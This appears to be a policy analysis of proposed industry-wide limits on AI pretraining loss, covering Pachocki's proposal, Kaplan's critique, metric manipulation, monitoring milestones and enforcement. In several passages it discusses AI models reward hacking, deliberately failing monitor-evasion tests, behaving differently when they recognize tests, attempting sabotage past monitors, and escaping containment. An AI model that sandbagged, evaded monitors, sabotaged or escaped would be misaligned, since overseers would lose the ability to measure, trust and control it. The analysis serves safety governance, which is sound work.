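The difference between 40% and 47% looks small for such a large change in what the models can do. Alongside the curve, Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

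### How fast is the loss falling?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for METR. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

The difference matters for anyone planning a limit, because a developer with a model at 0.76 would reach Pachocki's window in about five or six months at the new rate, compared with roughly three to four years at the old rate.

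However, a straight line through a few models can mislead. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the supposed average rate, but OpenAI had achieved it by early 2023. Mowshowitz points out that the loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's pretraining seems to improve in bursts separated by long gaps.

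gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation for the latest burst. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed a problem and then quickly made up lost ground. Such a burst could end when OpenAI had caught up, whereas an acceleration caused by AI doing the research might continue.

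Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI may have changed how it divided text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that it used only a small sample of unseen text. Neither problem seems likely to account for the whole break. But "seven times faster" describes the loss, not AI progress in general, which METR found to be about twice as fast as before at Anthropic. In a note of December 5, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which could explain why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while two capability indices do not. The note is preliminary, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

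### Pachocki's common limits

On November 22 Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone, and would then set another limit and milestone. In the main passage, reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Manheim, 2026), Pachocki also asks developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and how to attack the safety cases for them.

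This if-then commitment applies to all the leading developers together. Its advantage over the thresholds in their own frameworks is that a limit on loss could stop a developer before it built a model with a dangerous ability that no one had thought to list. A company that writes a threshold for biological weapons has to foresee that danger and design a test for it. Pachocki admits that he does not know what abilities will appear between losses of 0.68 and 0.70, and says developers may not be testing for them. Collman and colleagues criticized the existing frameworks for making little allowance for unforeseen dangers.

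Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra welcomed it too and described perplexity as a natural metric to base limits on.

### What the loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

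The main problem with using loss is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

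| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 15.5 points apart on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals more than a year of progress at the frontier. Kaplan found a smaller gap among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

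If developers had agreed not to train any model with a loss below 0.89, they would have had to give up GPT-4.5 but could still have trained o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities, not a maximum. A safety limit has to set a maximum, because it is meant to assure people that permitted models are not too dangerous.

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws assumed more capable systems would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Evidence was growing at the time that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's new curve contradicts that evidence, as Raschka (2026) observes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In less than two years, the fastest gains seem to have moved away from pretraining and partly back, so any limit tied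 to one stage of training could quickly become outdated. Limits on computing power could too. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's SB 53, even though some of them advanced the frontier.

### Could a loss limit make AI more dangerous?

Kaplan also worries that if a limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they might pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including cheating that the grader does not detect. Developers could therefore comply with a limit on loss while training models in ways more likely to produce the behavior that alarmed Amodei.

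In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for a developer to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That system could then help build even more capable ones without breaking the limit on pre-training perplexity.

Developers could also keep finding better pretraining methods without using them. Suppose they stop at a loss of 0.70 for six months while finding improvements that would lower loss by 0.156 a year. When the limit lifts, the next model could have a loss of about 0.62. It would pass through all of Pachocki's window in one step, leaving no chance to study a model in between. Someone might also steal the unused methods and give them to a developer that had never accepted the limit.

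Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on loss, if a reasonable third party administers it. They argue that a delay is harmful overall only if the later catch-up does more damage than the extra time prevents. They think the argument about reinforcement learning shows that the limit is incomplete, not that developers would be better off without one, because developers could add restrictions on later training once they had a working agreement. This seems right if companies treat the limit as a first step. If they present it as sufficient, a company could comply fully while its models became much more dangerous.

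### Tokens and the letter Z

Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, which makes a common number harder to define. Manheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token looks lower.

Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. If one developer splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other splits it into 160, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. Only the second model would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of words instead would give both models a loss of 1.04 per word.

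Several OpenAI employees replied to such criticism that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Manheim objected partly on grounds of fairness, arguing that a company that wants a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting. Developers would also have to measure loss on the same text, because Anthropic and OpenAI currently use different data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce a shared dataset without much difficulty.

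Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Companies usually want high test scores, but under this limit they would benefit from making a model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any correct token containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite, yet users would hardly notice.

A company could do this less obviously. Suppose one token in 100 is of a certain kind, and the company makes its model give these tokens a probability of one in a million instead of 50%. The average loss rises by about 0.13, so a model whose true loss is 0.68 would score about 0.81 and seem well short of the limit. An auditor could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to see whether its predictions suddenly improve. But legitimate changes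 in training methods can also alter the loss, so auditors may not always agree on what counts as cheating.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan supports sharing data on loss but wants limits to also take into account a capability score that reflects all of a model's training (such as the Epoch index), direct evidence on whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the results.

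These measures relate more directly to the dangers that worry people. A model that can evade its monitors is more dangerous than one that can't, even if both predict text equally well. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the amount of research AI does and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance.

Capabilities are also harder to measure than loss, as Kinniment and colleagues found for abilities relevant to AI research and as the wide range of METR's estimates for Anthropic suggests. A model might deliberately fail a test of its ability to evade monitors. And a developer gets a final capability score only after training the model, when thieves could already steal it. Loss has an advantage here because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Using both measures would be better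 than relying on either alone, with loss serving as an early warning and the later capability tests determining what the developer may do.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research instead of models. Companies would log how they use their computing power and restrict the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The restriction would slow the discovery of new methods, so developers would have fewer to store up for later. They would probably store up computing power instead, because they could switch it back to research when the restriction ended.

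This scheme needs a definition of research that improves capabilities. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that slows progress when applied, withstands companies' attempts to relabel their work, and is simple enough for experts to agree on. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. That is sensible for a safety rule, though it could restrict research that makes models safer.

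### A limit without a number

Nobody has yet set Pachocki's first limit. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he did not say that developers should stop at 0.70. Even if developers agreed on that figure, the public would not know from it how much risk the developers had accepted. American nuclear regulators limit damage to reactor cores as a practical substitute for a stated limit on deaths. Pachocki's limit, by contrast, is not tied to a stated level of risk, and Yudkowsky's remark suggests why it would be hard to supply one.

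The limit could still be useful. Larsen and colleagues think companies should slow down now because their methods for controlling and securing AI are already inadequate. If that is true, setting a limit soon matters more than choosing the exact figure. The limit would also be absolute in that a developer could not loosen it by pointing to a careless rival. But it would limit capability, and two developers that stopped at the same loss could pose very different risks if only one protected its model well.

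### When could developers continue?

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to "chain-of-thought" monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as the loss falls, and he expects models to recognize tests more often.

Developers would still have to agree on how well the successor must work before the example could become a requirement. Suppose a new monitor catches 99% of sabotage in tests, and a company's agents attempt sabotage 1,000 times a year. At that rate, ten attempts succeed. If the company then runs ten times as many agents, 100 succeed, even though the monitor is as good as before. Whether 99% is enough depends on what the agents could do and how much harm people will accept. The monitor may also catch well under 99% in actual use if the agents behave differently when they recognize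 a test.

In a comment on Manheim's post, the AI policy writer Zach Stein-Perlman objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a milestone that required such evidence could keep developers waiting for a very long time, and they would face growing commercial pressure to accept a weaker one. They would do better to agree on the milestone before anyone reached the limit.

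### Who would check?

Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who would decide whether a developer had crossed a limit or reached a milestone. Embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have evaluators from several organizations monitor how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams.

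Access alone may not be enough. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give little weight to their findings. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep errors in their measure of computing power to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. An error of that size might be tolerable for a limit on research, but for a loss of 0.70 it would be about 0.04, twice the width of Pachocki's window.

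If an evaluator found a violation, someone would also need to act on it. Amodei's proposed law could provide the legal force that the White House Accord and other voluntary agreements lack.

### Pauses without a shared limit

Companies have already paused or delayed training voluntarily. On November 30, Altman and Brockman published an essay on OpenAI's September pause in training, which was to last until the company had additional safeguards. The pause had the same basic form as Pachocki's proposal, except that OpenAI could decide for itself which safeguards were sufficient. According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about self-improvement. A six-week delay gives researchers some time, but it can end before they have resolved such concerns.

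Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

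Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This is correct, because a model could escape or sabotage research without being released to customers. A shared limit would therefore have to cover training and internal use as well as release. Pachocki's proposed limit would apply to development, so a company could not satisfy it by keeping a model internal.

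### Developers that do not join

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stop at a loss of 0.70, measured in the same way, while another developer at 0.80 carries on. If its loss falls by 0.156 a year, it will reach the limit in about eight months. If the first three have met their milestone by then, they can continue with better safeguards. If not, they must either let the outsider overtake them or abandon the agreement.

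The members could decide in advance whether the limit would still hold after an outsider crossed it. Without such a rule, each company might fall back on its own framework, and several of these frameworks have competitor clauses that would let a company do less for safety because a rival was careless. The members could instead agree to keep the limit for a fixed time after an outsider crossed it, and use that time to seek government action. They would lose part of their lead, but no company could end the agreement immediately by making a claim about a rival.

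A law would bind developers that refused to volunteer, at least within its territory. Amodei also wants government help because some useful forms of coordination between competing companies are legally difficult. His plan relies on international agreements to cover developers elsewhere, with export controls to slow China's progress in the meantime. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not require developers in either country to stop at a shared limit.
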